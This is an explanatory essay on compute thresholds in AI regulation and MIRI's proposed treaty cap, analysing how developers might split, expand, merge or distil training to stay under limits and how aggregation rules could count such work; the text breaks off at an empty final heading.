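# Staying just below AI treaty limits: splitting, sharing and dividing computing work, and the rules against it

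## Compute limits and what it means to stay just below them

Since 2023, the United States, the European Union and California have each written a compute threshold into a rule to regulate the most powerful AI models. Compute is the amount of calculation used to train a model. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group that expects superhuman AI built with present methods to end in catastrophe, has drafted a treaty that would ban training above a much lower threshold than those rules use.

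Any compute limit leaves room for a developer or state to split its work into pieces that each fall below the limit but together produce what the drafters meant to prevent. How well a limit prevents this depends on exactly what it counts and on how much a developer loses by splitting the work.

### Training compute

A model is a very large set of numbers, called parameters, and training adjusts them repeatedly against data. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) defines training compute as the total number of operations over the whole process, nearly always floating-point operations (FLOP). Training compute is therefore a total, not a speed. In the paper's example, an Nvidia A100 chip that performs 312 trillion operations a second performs about 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP in a week. Multiplying by the number of chips gives the figure for a training run.

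An outsider can also estimate the total without looking at any chips. For the type of model behind today's chatbots, the usual formula is C = 6ND, where C is compute, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one). The six is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each token. The model uses roughly one multiplication and one addition to make its prediction, and about four more operations are needed to work out how to correct the parameter afterwards. Training a model with 100 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens therefore takes 6 × 10^11 × 10^13 = 6 × 10^24 FLOP. That is about 32,000 A100s running for a week at their full rated speed, which real training runs don't reach.

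Some real models are about the size of this invented one. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), the full text of MIRI's proposal, estimates about 4 × 10^24 FLOP for DeepSeek-R1 and 5 × 10^24 for OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B.

More compute tends to produce a more capable model. As developers put more compute into the main training run (pre-training), the model's loss, meaning its error in predicting text, falls fairly predictably, a pattern researchers call scaling laws. Lower loss tends to go with better performance on tasks people care about, but this link is looser. In a post on its choice of numbers, MIRI points out that loss means nothing until someone ties it to real-world ability, and that scaling laws hold algorithms and data quality fixed. In practice both change. MIRI cites an estimate that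 the compute needed for a given capability falls about threefold a year, and thinks the recent trend is faster. At the threefold rate, a capability that takes 9 × 10^24 FLOP today would take 10^24 FLOP in two years.

So compute is only a rough measure of what a model can do, and the relationship between the two changes over time. Regulators use it anyway, mostly because developers can work it out before they train a model. They find out what the model can do only after training, and MIRI worries that by then it may be too late to contain it. Heim and Koessler add that compute is easy to calculate and that outsiders, such as the companies that rent out chips, can check it.

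### Caps and triggers

A compute threshold can be a cap, above which training is illegal, or a trigger, above which a developer may train as large a model as it likes if it meets duties such as reporting or testing. Heim and Koessler want triggers. They recommend using compute as an "initial filter" to identify which models regulators should look at, and they think it is too crude to determine on its own which safeguards a model needs.

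| Rule | Number | Kind | Effect above the number | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10^25 FLOP | Trigger | Presumption of systemic risk; the provider notifies the European Commission, evaluates the model and reports serious incidents | In force |
| California SB 53 | 10^26 FLOP | Trigger | The model counts as a "frontier model"; its developer owes publication and incident-reporting duties | In force |
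| US Executive Order 14110 | 10^26 FLOP | Trigger | The company notifies the government and shares safety test results | Rescinded in January 2025 |
| MIRI example agreement | 10^24 FLOP, any training | Cap | Ban | Proposal |
| | 10^23 FLOP, post-training | Cap | Ban | Proposal |
| | 10^22 FLOP | Trigger | Report, prior approval and monitoring | Proposal |
| | 16 H100-equivalents | Trigger | The cluster moves into a registered, monitored facility | Proposal |

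Post-training is the training a model gets after pre-training. An H100-equivalent is the computing capacity of one Nvidia H100 chip. Sixteen H100 chips cost about $500,000 in 2025, according to MIRI's *Summary* of the agreement, and form a cluster roughly the size of one at a well-funded university laboratory.

California's threshold of 10^26 FLOP is a hundred times MIRI's 10^24. The example model, at 6 × 10^24 FLOP, is below the thresholds in both laws and the old executive order, but the MIRI agreement would ban training it. MIRI uses an estimate that about 30 models had passed 10^25 FLOP by 2025, starting with GPT-4. A 10^24 FLOP training run costs around a million dollars. Because nobody knows how much compute a dangerous model needs, MIRI set its cap below today's frontier and left room to revise it.

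The distinction between the two kinds of limit is slightly less clear in MIRI's middle band, from 10^22 to 10^24 FLOP, where crossing the lower threshold triggers a requirement for permission to train. American and Chinese inspectors must approve the run, and they work alongside a treaty inspectorate that can pause it.

### The state of international limits

The laws in the table apply to companies. As of early December 2026, no compute cap is known to bind any country, and no government has publicly proposed one.

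The closest thing to a forum for negotiating a treaty limit on AI training is the dialogue on AI that the United States and China set up in September 2026, during Xi Jinping's visit to Washington. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (ChinaTechNews, 2026) quotes official texts that commit the two countries only to exchanging views on risks and benefits and opening a channel for reporting AI incidents. *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that on 10 November the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said he also expected the two sides to compare their methods for testing advanced models before release, which would still fall far short of a limit on training.

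When Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, they agreed, by Bessent's account, that humans should always take part in military decisions that involve AI. That understanding concerns how models are used, not their size. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* says no written statement from the talks included it. ("SI", for super intelligence, is the Trump administration's word for AI.) The next round of the dialogue was due on 27 November, according to UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, a Taiwanese report. It is uncertain whether it took place. In early December, The Free Press Journal's *Chinese Leaders Reject Calls From Anthropic & OpenAI To Slow Down*, relaying the South China Morning Post, described the status of both the dialogue and the incident channel as unclear.

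Neither government sounds ready for a cap. Trump told the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen that the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of AI (Daily Sabah, *Trump says US against 'globalist regulation' of AI in any form*). He softened this after the summit, saying that he and Xi both wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes" (Frudd, 2026, *Bessent*). On the Chinese side, Gao Wen, who directs the Peng Cheng Laboratory and sits on a national strategic advisory committee, argued in Hong Kong that restrictions should target systems that could exceed their design limits or rewrite their own goals, rather than AI progress as a whole. A compute limit would be an odd way to write such restrictions, because they concern how systems behave. Scher and colleagues concede that the political will for their agreement does not yet exist.

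So nobody has seen a state work around a compute cap. The evidence has to come from triggers, from the technical record of how developers can split up computing work, and from other fields that regulate with numerical limits.

### Structuring

Suppose MIRI's cap of 10^24 FLOP were in force and a developer wanted to train the example model, which takes 6 × 10^24. It could commit an open violation by training the model anyway and risking a response from the other parties, or a secret violation by training it in a facility it has told nobody about. It could settle for a model that takes less than 10^24 FLOP, in which case the cap has worked. Or it could do the 6 × 10^24 FLOP in pieces, each under 10^24, declare every piece truthfully, and still end up with the model or something close to it.

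This last approach, called structuring, is to split an activity into pieces that each fall under a limit so that the limit does not apply to the whole. The term comes from financial law, where it refers to breaking up cash payments to stay below a reporting threshold.

Structuring differs from secret violation in that the developer need not hide anything. Inspectors could find every chip, log every run and confirm every figure and still have no breach to report, so better verification doesn't help much. An aggregation rule, which specifies the pieces inspectors must add together before comparing the sum with the limit, helps more. Once a treaty has one, the same conduct becomes a violation, and a developer who wants to continue has to lie about how the pieces relate. That is some progress, since such lies leave traces in code, staff and data that inspectors can look for.

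Distinguishing structuring from actually doing less is harder. A developer that trains at 9 × 10^23 FLOP and stops is obeying the cap, however close it comes, and we should expect many models just below any cap that works. One company training several small models is also weak evidence of structuring if the models do different jobs and are never combined. What the pieces amount to together is a better guide than motive, because developers also train in stages for ordinary engineering reasons.

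A real case can also fall into more than one of these categories. MIRI calculates that 16 H100s, the largest cluster its agreement leaves unregistered, would need 730 days to reach 10^24 FLOP, which is long enough that somebody might notice. A developer who linked many such clusters for one large run would be structuring against the registration rule to break the training cap in secret.

### Heim and Koessler's argument

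Heim and Koessler give a well-known reason to think that compute limits are hard to get around, which they list among the advantages of compute as a measure. For a given architecture and training algorithm, a developer who trains with less compute to escape a threshold gets a less capable model, which generally poses less of the risk that worried the regulator. Heim and Koessler grant that better algorithms let everyone reach the same capability with less compute, but they class this as gradual progress in the field, to which regulators can respond by updating the threshold, and not as circumvention.

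This is right for the developer they have in mind. If training of the example model stopped at 1.6 trillion tokens instead of 10 trillion, its compute would fall to 9.6 × 10^23 FLOP, just under MIRI's cap. The model would have trained on less than a sixth of its data, and the scaling laws predict that it would be clearly worse.

Now suppose the developer trains in seven stages of about 1.43 trillion tokens, each starting from the previous stage's final parameters. Each stage takes roughly 8.6 × 10^23 FLOP. If the rule counts each stage from zero, all seven are lawful, yet the developer has still trained the same 100 billion parameters on the same 10 trillion tokens. Heim and Koessler's argument depends on total compute falling, but here the total is unchanged and only the figure on each declaration is smaller. Capability depends on the total compute that has gone into the parameters, regardless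 of how many runs the developer lists.

This is the crudest case, and a drafter could deal with it in one sentence about adding up stages. Other ways of dividing the work are harder to add up, and some of them take the developer longer or produce a worse result. Where division reduces capability, a weaker form of Heim and Koessler's point holds, because the developer gets only part of what it wanted and the limit has partly worked. The size of that loss is an empirical question, and it will differ between methods.

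Their advice on what to count widens the gap, at least if someone applies it to a cap instead of a trigger. They would count only pre-training, not fine-tuning or other post-training, because existing scaling laws describe pre-training, because fine-tuning usually adds only about 1% to the compute (about 14% in the largest ordinary case they know of), and because so many downstream developers fine-tune the same model that constantly re-measuring it would be unworkable. But they also report that post-training enhancements can raise a model's capabilities by as much as a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute would. That omission is acceptable if a regulator uses compute only to decide which models to examine. Under a cap, it would leave uncounted a stage of development that can add a lot of capability with little compute. The 1% and 14% figures are also dated, since developers now put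 far more compute into reinforcement learning than they did in 2024. MIRI's separate ban on post-training above 10^23 FLOP, a tenth of its main cap, looks like a sensible correction.

### Why automatic consequences raise the exposure

Heim and Koessler were defending thresholds that trigger further duties, which give developers only a modest incentive to split a training run. A provider that crosses 10^25 FLOP in the EU has to pay for notification, evaluation and reporting, but it keeps the model. Splitting the run to avoid those duties would save compliance costs but make the engineering harder. It might also fail, because the Commission can designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk if its capabilities warrant it.

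A cap puts the model itself at stake, so a developer will put up with far more trouble to stay under it. Automatic consequences make this worse. A treaty could impose sanctions for crossing 10^24 FLOP, with no vote and no finding about danger. Rivals have good reason to like such a treaty, because neither has to trust the other's judgment or can haggle over whether a breach was serious. But a rule that makes 1.1 × 10^24 FLOP a breach whatever the explanation also makes 9 × 10^23 compliant, so a state that has divided its work can cite the treaty's text in its defence. An official conducting a review could ask what the pieces are for, but nobody has the authority to ask that under an automatic rule.

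States can probably also divide computing work to stay below a treaty's limits more easily than firms can. A government can spread a project over several companies and then interpret the treaty's definitions in its own law, while a company that divides its work is subject to courts and regulators it doesn't control.

The MIRI agreement is only partly automatic. The ban applies at a fixed number, but an Executive Council, at first just the United States and China, decides whether a confirmed violation leads to more monitoring, the surrender of hardware or a call for sanctions. The agreement also monitors training runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, which makes it harder to evade the ban by splitting a run. Training the example model in seven stages would bring each stage under 10^24 FLOP, but a developer would need about 600 stages to keep each below 10^22 and avoid monitoring. A developer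 who used seven would have to submit seven related runs for approval, and the inspectors could refuse.

That protection depends on someone judging whether to approve a run, and an automatic treaty has no such judgment. Relying on the Council also has a weakness, because MIRI's draft has it act by unanimous consensus. With two members, a state accused of structuring would presumably have a say in its own case, although the draft also allows signatories to act separately on credible evidence that someone is trying to build superintelligence. Drafters who distrust such a council and prefer a numerical limit that applies automatically must rely entirely on the aggregation rule for protection.

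## Splitting one training effort into several runs

An aggregation rule has to define the units it adds together. For training, the natural unit is the run, but the term is imprecise. A run is the work done between starting a job on a cluster and stopping it, and developers stop jobs for routine reasons, such as a failed chip or a wish to test the model before continuing. Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025), in *Training Compute Thresholds – Key Considerations for the EU AI Act*, a study for the European Commission's research service, warn that continuous and multi-stage training makes the idea of a discrete run "increasingly ambiguous".

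Composer 2, a coding model from Cursor, is an ordinary example of training in stages. According to the *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026), its developers started from the weights (parameters) of Kimi K2.5, another company's model, and continued pre-training on a data mix dominated by code. They did most of this on sequences of 32,000 tokens, then moved to much longer sequences, and finished with brief fine-tuning on coding tasks. They then applied reinforcement learning. Someone could fairly count all this as one, three or four runs.

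### Five runs under a cap

Suppose a treaty forbids any training run above 10^24 FLOP but does not define "run". A developer trains a model with 100 billion parameters in five declared runs, each using 8 × 10^23 FLOP (about 1.3 trillion tokens). Each later run starts from the weights saved at the end of the previous one.

| Run | Compute in this run | Cumulative compute | Lawful if each run counts alone | Lawful if compute accumulates |
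|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 × 10^23 | 8 × 10^23 | Yes | Yes |
| 2 | 8 × 10^23 | 1.6 × 10^24 | Yes | No |
| 3 | 8 × 10^23 | 2.4 × 10^24 | Yes | No |
| 4 | 8 × 10^23 | 3.2 × 10^24 | Yes | No |
| 5 | 8 × 10^23 | 4 × 10^24 | Yes | No |

Training the finished model takes 4 × 10^24 FLOP in total, about what MIRI estimates for DeepSeek-R1, but no single declaration exceeds the cap. If the cap applies to the cumulative total, the developer has only 2 × 10^23 FLOP left after the first run and must stop a quarter of the way through the second.

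Pistillo and Villalobos (2025), in *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*, describe a two-step version. A developer that has a Model A just below a threshold and wants a Model B above it trains A further, using an amount of compute that is itself below the threshold, instead of training B from scratch. They found that the US executive order left it unclear whether the additional compute counted, while the EU's word "cumulative" probably covers it.

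A developer that stops four times loses almost no capability, provided it saves more than the weights. The optimiser (the algorithm that adjusts the parameters) stores information about its recent adjustments, and the size of each adjustment follows a schedule, shrinking towards the end of training. If the developer saves both this information and its place in the schedule, the resumed run performs essentially the same calculation as an uninterrupted one. Restarting would probably reduce capability somewhat if every run had to complete the schedule and produce a finished model, but a cap alone doesn't require that.

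Training for longer eventually stops helping. In *Trajectory Soup*, Huang, Tian and colleagues (2026) studied mid-training, a stage after general pre-training in which developers train the model on selected data to build particular skills. Performance rose quickly, levelled off and then fell as training continued. The same would happen in one long run on the same data, so dividing the work doesn't cause the decline.

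This is also the easiest variant to count. Researchers already add up the compute from each stage when they want a fair comparison between training methods. *KITE* (2026), a study of enlarging a trained model, calculates training compute as C = 3(D_s f_s + D_c f_c), where D_s and D_c are the tokens in the original and continued stages, and f_s and f_c are the operations the model needs to process one token in each. The factor of three accounts for the additional operations needed to correct the parameters. For an ordinary model, f is about 2N, so each stage again comes to 6ND. The total in that study was only about 5 × 10^21 FLOP, but the calculation is no harder for larger runs, as long as the same developer ran both stages and kept its records.

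### Enlarging a trained model

A developer can also make the model bigger between stages, for example by adding layers or widening existing ones. In this method, called model expansion, the parameters of a small trained model become the starting values for part of a larger one, and training continues.

This saves compute because a small model costs less per token. Bu (2025), in *Scaling depth capacity via zero/one-layer model expansion*, sets out the arithmetic. Training N_large parameters for T steps, with B tokens in each step, takes 6·B·T·N_large operations. If the model has only N_small parameters for the first τ steps, the total drops to

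6·B·(τ·N_small + (T − τ)·N_large).

If a developer trains a tiny model for 80% of the steps and then expands it, only the last fifth of the steps require the full-size model's computation. Bu, a researcher at Meta, grew models with one layer or none into a 60-layer model with 7 billion parameters, and reports using about 80% less computation than training the full-size model from the start, with a final loss within 0.2% of that run's.

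Pistillo and Villalobos, drawing on earlier work, put the saving at 20 to 76%. The 76% figure is for an image model, while the savings for the language models in their list ranged from roughly 22 to 60%.

A cumulative count catches a developer who trains a small model and then expands it, using less than 10^24 FLOP for each step but more than that in total. However, it doesn't adjust for the compute that expansion saves. If expansion halves the compute a model needs, a developer with a complete and honest total of 10^24 FLOP gets a model that would otherwise have taken 2 × 10^24. With a 76% saving, the equivalent is about 4.2 × 10^24, slightly more than the five runs provide. Pistillo and Villalobos therefore suggest a lower threshold for expanded models, at half or even a fifth of the normal one.

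More recent evidence makes a reduction that large hard to justify. *When is Warmstarting Effective for Scaling Language Models?* (Mallik, Janowski and colleagues, 2026) compared growing a small model into a larger one with training the larger one from scratch, at sizes from 14 million to 1.2 billion parameters. Doubling the size gave the most reliable gains, and beyond a certain growth factor, training from scratch did just as well. The gains were also clearest below 20 tokens per parameter and shrank as training went on. Section 1's example model is trained on five times that, or 100 tokens per parameter (10 trillion tokens for 100 billion parameters). The paper's main comparison also leaves out the compute used to train the small model, which it treats as unknown. A cumulative count would include that compute, which would reduce the gain further.

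This is hard to reconcile with Bu, who reports three- to fivefold gains in efficiency at 50 and 100 tokens per parameter and says the advantage increases with scale. Their methods differed, however. Mallik and colleagues widened finished models without the optimiser's memory, while Bu added layers in the middle of a planned run. Both results come from training runs far below the cap. A 7-billion-parameter model would need about 24 trillion tokens to reach 10^24 FLOP, far more text than Bu's data set holds.

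Developers have enlarged bigger models than these. *Expanding Foundational Language Capabilities in Open-Source LLMs through a Korean Case Study* (2025) describes a model made by adding depth and width to Llama 3 70B. *Beyond Sunk Costs* (2025) lists three others, including FLM-101B, and notes that their developers published limited technical analysis. Expansion therefore works at that size, but it is unclear how much computing it saves. Mallik and colleagues find it largely absent from production pipelines. If it could save 80% at the frontier, the companies that spend the most on computing would have a strong reason to use it, though they might not disclose that they had.

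### Combining separately trained parts

The five runs happen one after another. A developer in a hurry might instead train several copies of a model at once and merge them, usually by averaging their parameters.

Huang and colleagues started several branches from one shared checkpoint (a saved set of weights) and gave each a slightly different recipe, such as a different data order or learning rate. They dropped any branch whose training loss strayed more than 1% from the baseline. They averaged the best few checkpoints within each remaining branch, then averaged the results across branches into one model of the original size. For the same total number of training tokens, the merged model did better than the best average of checkpoints from a single run, and its advantage grew when they added more branches and the compute to train them.

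Their theory helps to explain the gain. If all the branches lie close to the same good solution, the expected error of the merged model above the best achievable is roughly

bias + V_within/(N·K) + V_between/N,

where N is the number of branches, K the effective number of independent checkpoints from each, and the two V terms measure random scatter within a branch and between branches. More branches shrink the scatter. The bias includes whatever error all of them share, and averaging can't remove that. In mid-training, where a longer run had stopped improving anyway, less scatter was worth having. In pre-training a longer run keeps reducing the shared error, so five branches with 1.3 trillion tokens each should fall well short of one model that has seen 6.7 trillion.

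The branches also need a common starting point, which someone has to train first. Huang and colleagues count only the tokens used to train the branches in mid-training, so their budget excludes the shared pre-training. Their result provides little evidence about merging models trained separately from the beginning.

Compute is harder to count when models are merged than when one model's training is continued. If a base model takes 6 × 10^23 FLOP and each of five branches adds 3 × 10^23, any one branch totals 9 × 10^23, which is under the cap. Adding up the five finished models gives 4.5 × 10^24, but that counts the base five times. Erben and colleagues recommend counting the shared base once and adding the unique compute of every branch, for a total of 2.1 × 10^24. They concede that this overstates what merging achieves, because capability rises less than the compute total. Under a reporting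 trigger, the overstatement means some paperwork for the developer. Under a cap, it could ban a model no more capable than a lawful one, which may be tolerable since the developer can train fewer branches.

Erben and colleagues are more lenient in two other cases. In one, a developer combines several trained models into a mixture of experts (a model that activates only some of its parts for each token), and they would count only the largest component. Ten components of 9 × 10^23 FLOP each would then count as 9 × 10^23, although training them took 9 × 10^24. The researchers acknowledge that this could hide compute and say regulators should reconsider if developers exploit it. They had found no sign of that, but they were writing about a trigger rather than a cap. A treaty with a cap would do better to add up the components' compute from the start.

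The other case is discarded branches, which they exclude entirely as general experimentation. This makes sense for failed experiments, but it also means a developer could train twenty branches, keep the best five and declare only those. Counting all twenty would prevent this, but it would also count a lot of ordinary research.

### Running the model instead of training it

In the cases described so far, developers use all the compute to change a model's parameters, so a better definition of training can cover it. Developers can also use compute for inference, which means running a trained model. The model might attempt a problem a hundred times and submit its best answer, or reason at length before answering. *Beyond Training* (2026) compares the existing compute thresholds and finds that none of them attaches an obligation to inference.

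Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that using 100 to 1,000 times more inference compute than is usual for a model's size cuts the training compute needed for the same performance by a factor of about 100. Beyond that, the gains usually level off. Mathematics and coding are exceptions, where 100,000 to a million times more inference compute can replace 1,000 to 10,000 times more training compute. These figures come from a 2023 analysis, and Pistillo and Villalobos warn that the experiments behind their estimates weren't designed to measure such reductions.

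Taken at face value, the rate would let a developer under a cap of 10^24 FLOP match a model trained on 10^26. They doubt that many would bother, because every use of the model would take more compute. How much that matters depends on how often the model runs. By their rule of thumb, a typical model trained on 10^24 FLOP needs about 10^11 FLOP per token of output, and this rises with the square root of training compute, so the larger model would need about 10^12. To match it, the capped model would need between 10^13 and 10^14. The developer saves about 10^26 FLOP in training, which covers the extra compute for roughly 1 to 10 trillion tokens of output. A popular chatbot could reach that total. A state laboratory with a limited number of hard questions might never reach it, and is more likely than a chatbot developer to want a way around a treaty.

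Reasoning models have since changed the trade between training and inference compute, because their extra inference depends on extra training, usually reinforcement learning, that teaches them to work through long intermediate steps. According to Erben and colleagues, about 20% of DeepSeek-R1's compute went into post-training and brought disproportionately large improvements, though they caution that this is a single case. On MIRI's estimate of the model's total compute, 20% is about 8 × 10^23 FLOP, eight times the separate limit that MIRI proposes for post-training. A cap on post-training would therefore restrict part of this trade.

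Other recent work suggests that the exchange rate between training and inference isn't constant. *Learning Shrinks the Hard Tail* (2026) analyses a simple linear model in which training makes each extra attempt more useful, until the effect levels off. In that setting, it is best to train to that point before using much compute on attempts. If large language models behave similarly, a low cap on training compute also limits what a developer can get from inference. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) adds that repeated attempts tend to share the same mistakes, the program that picks the best answer may be unreliable, and too much deliberation can make answers to easy questions worse. Neither paper replaces the older figures, which are safest as order-of-magnitude estimates for tasks whose answers are easy to check.

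Pistillo and Villalobos would convert unusually heavy inference into its training equivalent and add that to the count. This is difficult to apply to a cap because inspectors can approve a training run in advance, but the model's operator chooses how much inference to use afterwards and can change it from one question to the next.

#### Synthetic data

Developers can also use inference to produce training data. Such synthetic data can make a small model much better at a narrow task. Erben and colleagues cite a model with 1.3 billion parameters whose score on a test of school mathematics rose from 45% to 68% after fine-tuning on synthetic data, which took about 2% of the original training compute. They add that small models still seem to lack the flexibility of large ones across subjects.

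Producing training data can take far more compute than learning from it. AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's Go program, learned from games it played against itself. According to Erben and colleagues, it used about 5.4 × 10^13 FLOP to search for each move and about 10^11 to train on the result. Counting only the training step would have missed more than 99% of the compute.

They propose counting data generation only if the data depend on the current state of the model in training, as in self-play. They leave out synthetic text that any developer could reuse, partly because it is hard to tell from a data set which model wrote it. However, they note that a recital of the EU AI Act lists synthetic data generation among the activities that count. This test is hard to apply when a developer pauses between runs, has its latest model write a large body of text and trains the next version on it, because the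 text is reusable in principle but was made for one successor. For data that developers generate themselves, a cap would be safer if it followed the recital. Learning from another company's model (distillation) raises further attribution problems.

### How better algorithms wear down a fixed cap

Even if every developer reports honestly and nobody divides their computing work, a fixed cap permits more capable models each year, because the compute needed for a given capability keeps falling. MIRI cites a threefold yearly rate, but this is an estimate. Erben and colleagues say that testing the rate directly is prohibitively expensive, so it makes sense to try a slower and a faster rate as well.

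| Assumed yearly reduction in compute needed | Years until the equal of a 6 × 10^24 model fits under 10^24 | Years until the equal of a 10^26 model does |
|---|---|---|
| Twofold | 2.6 | 6.6 |
| Threefold | 1.6 | 4.2 |
| Fivefold | 1.1 | 2.9 |

Structuring the work as five runs yields four times the permitted compute, which is worth about 15 months of ordinary progress at the threefold yearly rate. A treaty that outlaws structuring but never revises its compute limit gains little more than a year. But the two effects multiply, so a developer who structures its runs and also uses ordinary progress ends up about 15 months further ahead than progress alone would put it.

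The AI company Cohere made a version of this argument in *The Limits of Thresholds* (2024), which points to small models that outperform much larger ones, such as Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters against Falcon with 180 billion. It also warns that thresholds give developers an incentive to game them. The general point about better methods holds, but the comparison is weaker than it looks because it is based on parameters, not compute, and a small model trained on a lot of text can use more compute than its size suggests.

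Progress can also affect the unit of measurement. BitNet, an experimental design, replaces most multiplications with simpler operations on numbers with very few bits. From its energy use, Erben and colleagues derive a formula of about 0.16ND in place of 6ND, which would reduce the example model's total from 6 × 10^24 to 1.6 × 10^23 FLOP, well under the cap. This adjustment looks too generous because energy use is a poor guide to the number of operations, but a treaty that counts operations does have to define what an operation is.

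The obvious remedy is to lower the cap as methods improve. For the EU's trigger, Erben and colleagues instead recommend an increase from 10^25 to 10^26 FLOP, so that regulators can concentrate on the 10 or 20 most advanced models rather than on everything above a fixed level of capability. But a cap meant to keep a dangerous capability out of reach can't rise with the most advanced models. If it fell threefold every year, a cap of 10^24 FLOP would drop to about 4 × 10^21 after five years. At MIRI's price of around a million dollars for 10^24 FLOP, a training run of that size would cost about $4,000, and inspectors would have to look for such runs in university departments and among hobbyists.

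## Building on models that others have released

A cumulative count of training compute is harder to keep when someone else did the first stage of training. Many companies publish open weights, meaning a trained model's parameters that anyone can download, run and train further. A developer that starts from one of these models benefits from compute it didn't use itself. A treaty that caps compute must specify whether that earlier compute counts toward the developer's own limit, and both always counting it and never counting it cause problems.

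### gpt-oss-120B under a cap of 10^24 FLOP

Scher and colleagues estimate that OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120B took about 5 × 10^24 FLOP to train, five times their proposed cap. If a company adapted the model to its own field with another 5 × 10^22 FLOP, or 1% of the original compute, the work would cost about $50,000 at MIRI's prices and take about five weeks on 16 H100s.

If only new compute counts, the company has used a twentieth of its allowance. If inherited compute counts as well, the total is 5.05 × 10^24 FLOP, and the inherited part alone exceeds the cap. Any change to gpt-oss-120B would then be unlawful, even an afternoon of fine-tuning by a hobbyist.

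That ban would outlaw much ordinary work. According to Pistillo and Villalobos, the model-sharing site Hugging Face listed more than 80,000 modified versions of Meta's Llama models alone at the end of 2024. Some fine-tuning takes less than 0.01% of the compute used in pre-training. Scher and colleagues estimate that 50 to 100 models had passed 10^24 FLOP by mid-2025, and the ban would cover derivatives of every one with published weights. It would also add little safety, because anyone could still run the original models.

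Ignoring inherited compute, by contrast, makes the limit too loose. A developer that trains from scratch must stop at 10^24 FLOP, but one that starts from gpt-oss-120B can add 9 × 10^23 FLOP and have a model trained with 5.9 × 10^24 in total, of which it did less than a sixth itself. When someone publishes a better model, the developer can start again from that one with a new allowance of 10^24 FLOP.

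As a middle course, Pistillo and Villalobos suggest counting fine-tuning only when it exceeds 15% of the compute that trained the original model, whether it is done at once or in stages. They derive the figure from a well-known scaling law. Loss varies by about 1% by chance, so they require a 2% improvement before treating it as a real gain. Under that law, lowering loss by 2% takes 0.98^(−1/0.15) ≈ 1.144 times the compute, an increase of 14.4%, which they round up to 15%.

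MIRI's draft agreement sets a separate limit of 10^23 FLOP on post-training, which doesn't count the computing used to train the original model. Scher and colleagues reason that nobody can stop people from using weights that are already public, but that inspectors can prevent large modifications. The draft treats any further training of a model that predates the agreement as post-training, so a developer can't escape the lower limit by calling its work continued pre-training.

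| Compute added to gpt-oss-120B | Only new compute counts | Inherited compute counts | 15% rule | MIRI's draft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 × 10^22 (1%) | Lawful | Banned | Lawful | Lawful with approval |
| 5 × 10^23 (10%) | Lawful | Banned | Lawful | Banned |
| 9 × 10^23 (18%) | Lawful | Banned | Banned | Banned |

Pistillo and Villalobos wrote the 15% rule as a reporting trigger. It works poorly as a cap because the allowance grows with the training compute of the inherited model. For gpt-oss-120B, the allowance is 7.5 × 10^23 FLOP. For an open model trained on 10^26 FLOP, it would be 1.5 × 10^25, fifteen times what the same developer could lawfully use to train its own model. MIRI's fixed limit avoids this problem, but the draft applies it to "any post-training run", so it is unclear whether several runs of 9 × 10^22 FLOP on the same model would count together. Inspectors would at least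 know about each run, since every run above 10^22 FLOP needs their approval.

Both limits also miss improvements that take little compute. Pistillo and Villalobos mention one fine-tuning method that greatly improved a model's performance on practical tasks using 0.1 to 1% of the model's pre-training compute. For gpt-oss-120B, that would be 5 × 10^21 to 5 × 10^22 FLOP. A limit on post-training prevents someone from largely retraining an open model, but it won't stop every large gain.

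The conflict over inherited compute is most serious under a low cap. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight treaty proposals, four of which name thresholds. MIRI's proposal has the lowest ban on total training compute, at 10^24. The other thresholds are 10^25 in one proposal and 10^27 in two. Under a cap of 10^27, the compute inherited from gpt-oss-120B would use 0.5% of the allowance, so drafters could count it without outlawing anyone's fine-tuning. MIRI's proposal is also the only one that bans post-training outright above a numerical threshold.

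### Finding the original figure

Applying either a cumulative count or a percentage rule requires knowing how much compute went into the original model. Scher and colleagues found confident estimates for only some of the notable models they charted, because developers publish too little. Open weights help only partly, because they reveal how many parameters a model has but not how many tokens its developer trained it on.

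Rough estimates of training compute can be far off, as with Kimi K3, an open model that the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in July 2026. *Kimi K3火了，月之暗面回应争议* (李, 2026) reports that it has 2.8 trillion parameters but activates only 16 of its 896 experts at a time. A Moonshot executive, Huang Zhenxin, used 20 trillion tokens as an example when he explained the company's training method. If K3 was trained on that many, the 6ND formula gives 3.4 × 10^26 FLOP with all the parameters and about 6 × 10^24 with only the active share. It is correct to count only the active parameters, though the true figure would be somewhat higher because some parts of such a model run for every token. An outsider who counted all the parameters would put K3 above California's threshold when it might be below the EU's.

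Both estimates exceed 10^24, so the result under MIRI's cap would be the same with either. For models closer to the cap, a developer could plausibly argue for whichever estimate suited it. A fixed limit on post-training is easier to apply because it depends only on the second developer's own work.

### Learning from a model's outputs

A developer can also benefit from another model without using its weights. In distillation, a developer trains one model (the student) to reproduce the outputs of another (the teacher). The developer runs the teacher on a large set of questions or texts, discards the poor answers, and trains the student on the rest, often including the teacher's intermediate reasoning.

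With access to the teacher's weights, the developer can copy more than the finished text. For each token, the teacher assigns a probability to every possible continuation, and the student can learn to match the whole set. A common measure of the mismatch is

Σ p_j log(p_j / q_j),

where p_j is the teacher's probability for candidate token j and q_j is the student's. The sum is zero when the two agree, and training pushes it down. These probabilities carry more information than the single token the teacher happened to pick. A customer who reaches a closed model over the internet usually gets only the text.

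The compute behind a student model is hard to count because it is used in three steps. If the teacher is the example model with 100 billion parameters, and a student with 10 billion learns from 10 trillion tokens of its output, training the student takes 6 × 10^23 FLOP, which is under the cap. Running the teacher takes about two operations per parameter for each token, or 2 × 10^24 FLOP, which alone is twice the cap. Training the teacher took 6 × 10^24 FLOP. The student's total is therefore 6 × 10^23, 2.6 × 10^24 or 8.6 × 10^24 FLOP, depending on how many of these steps are counted. If the developer buys the outputs from another company, that company runs the teacher and records the work as ordinary service to a customer.

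### How much compute distillation saves

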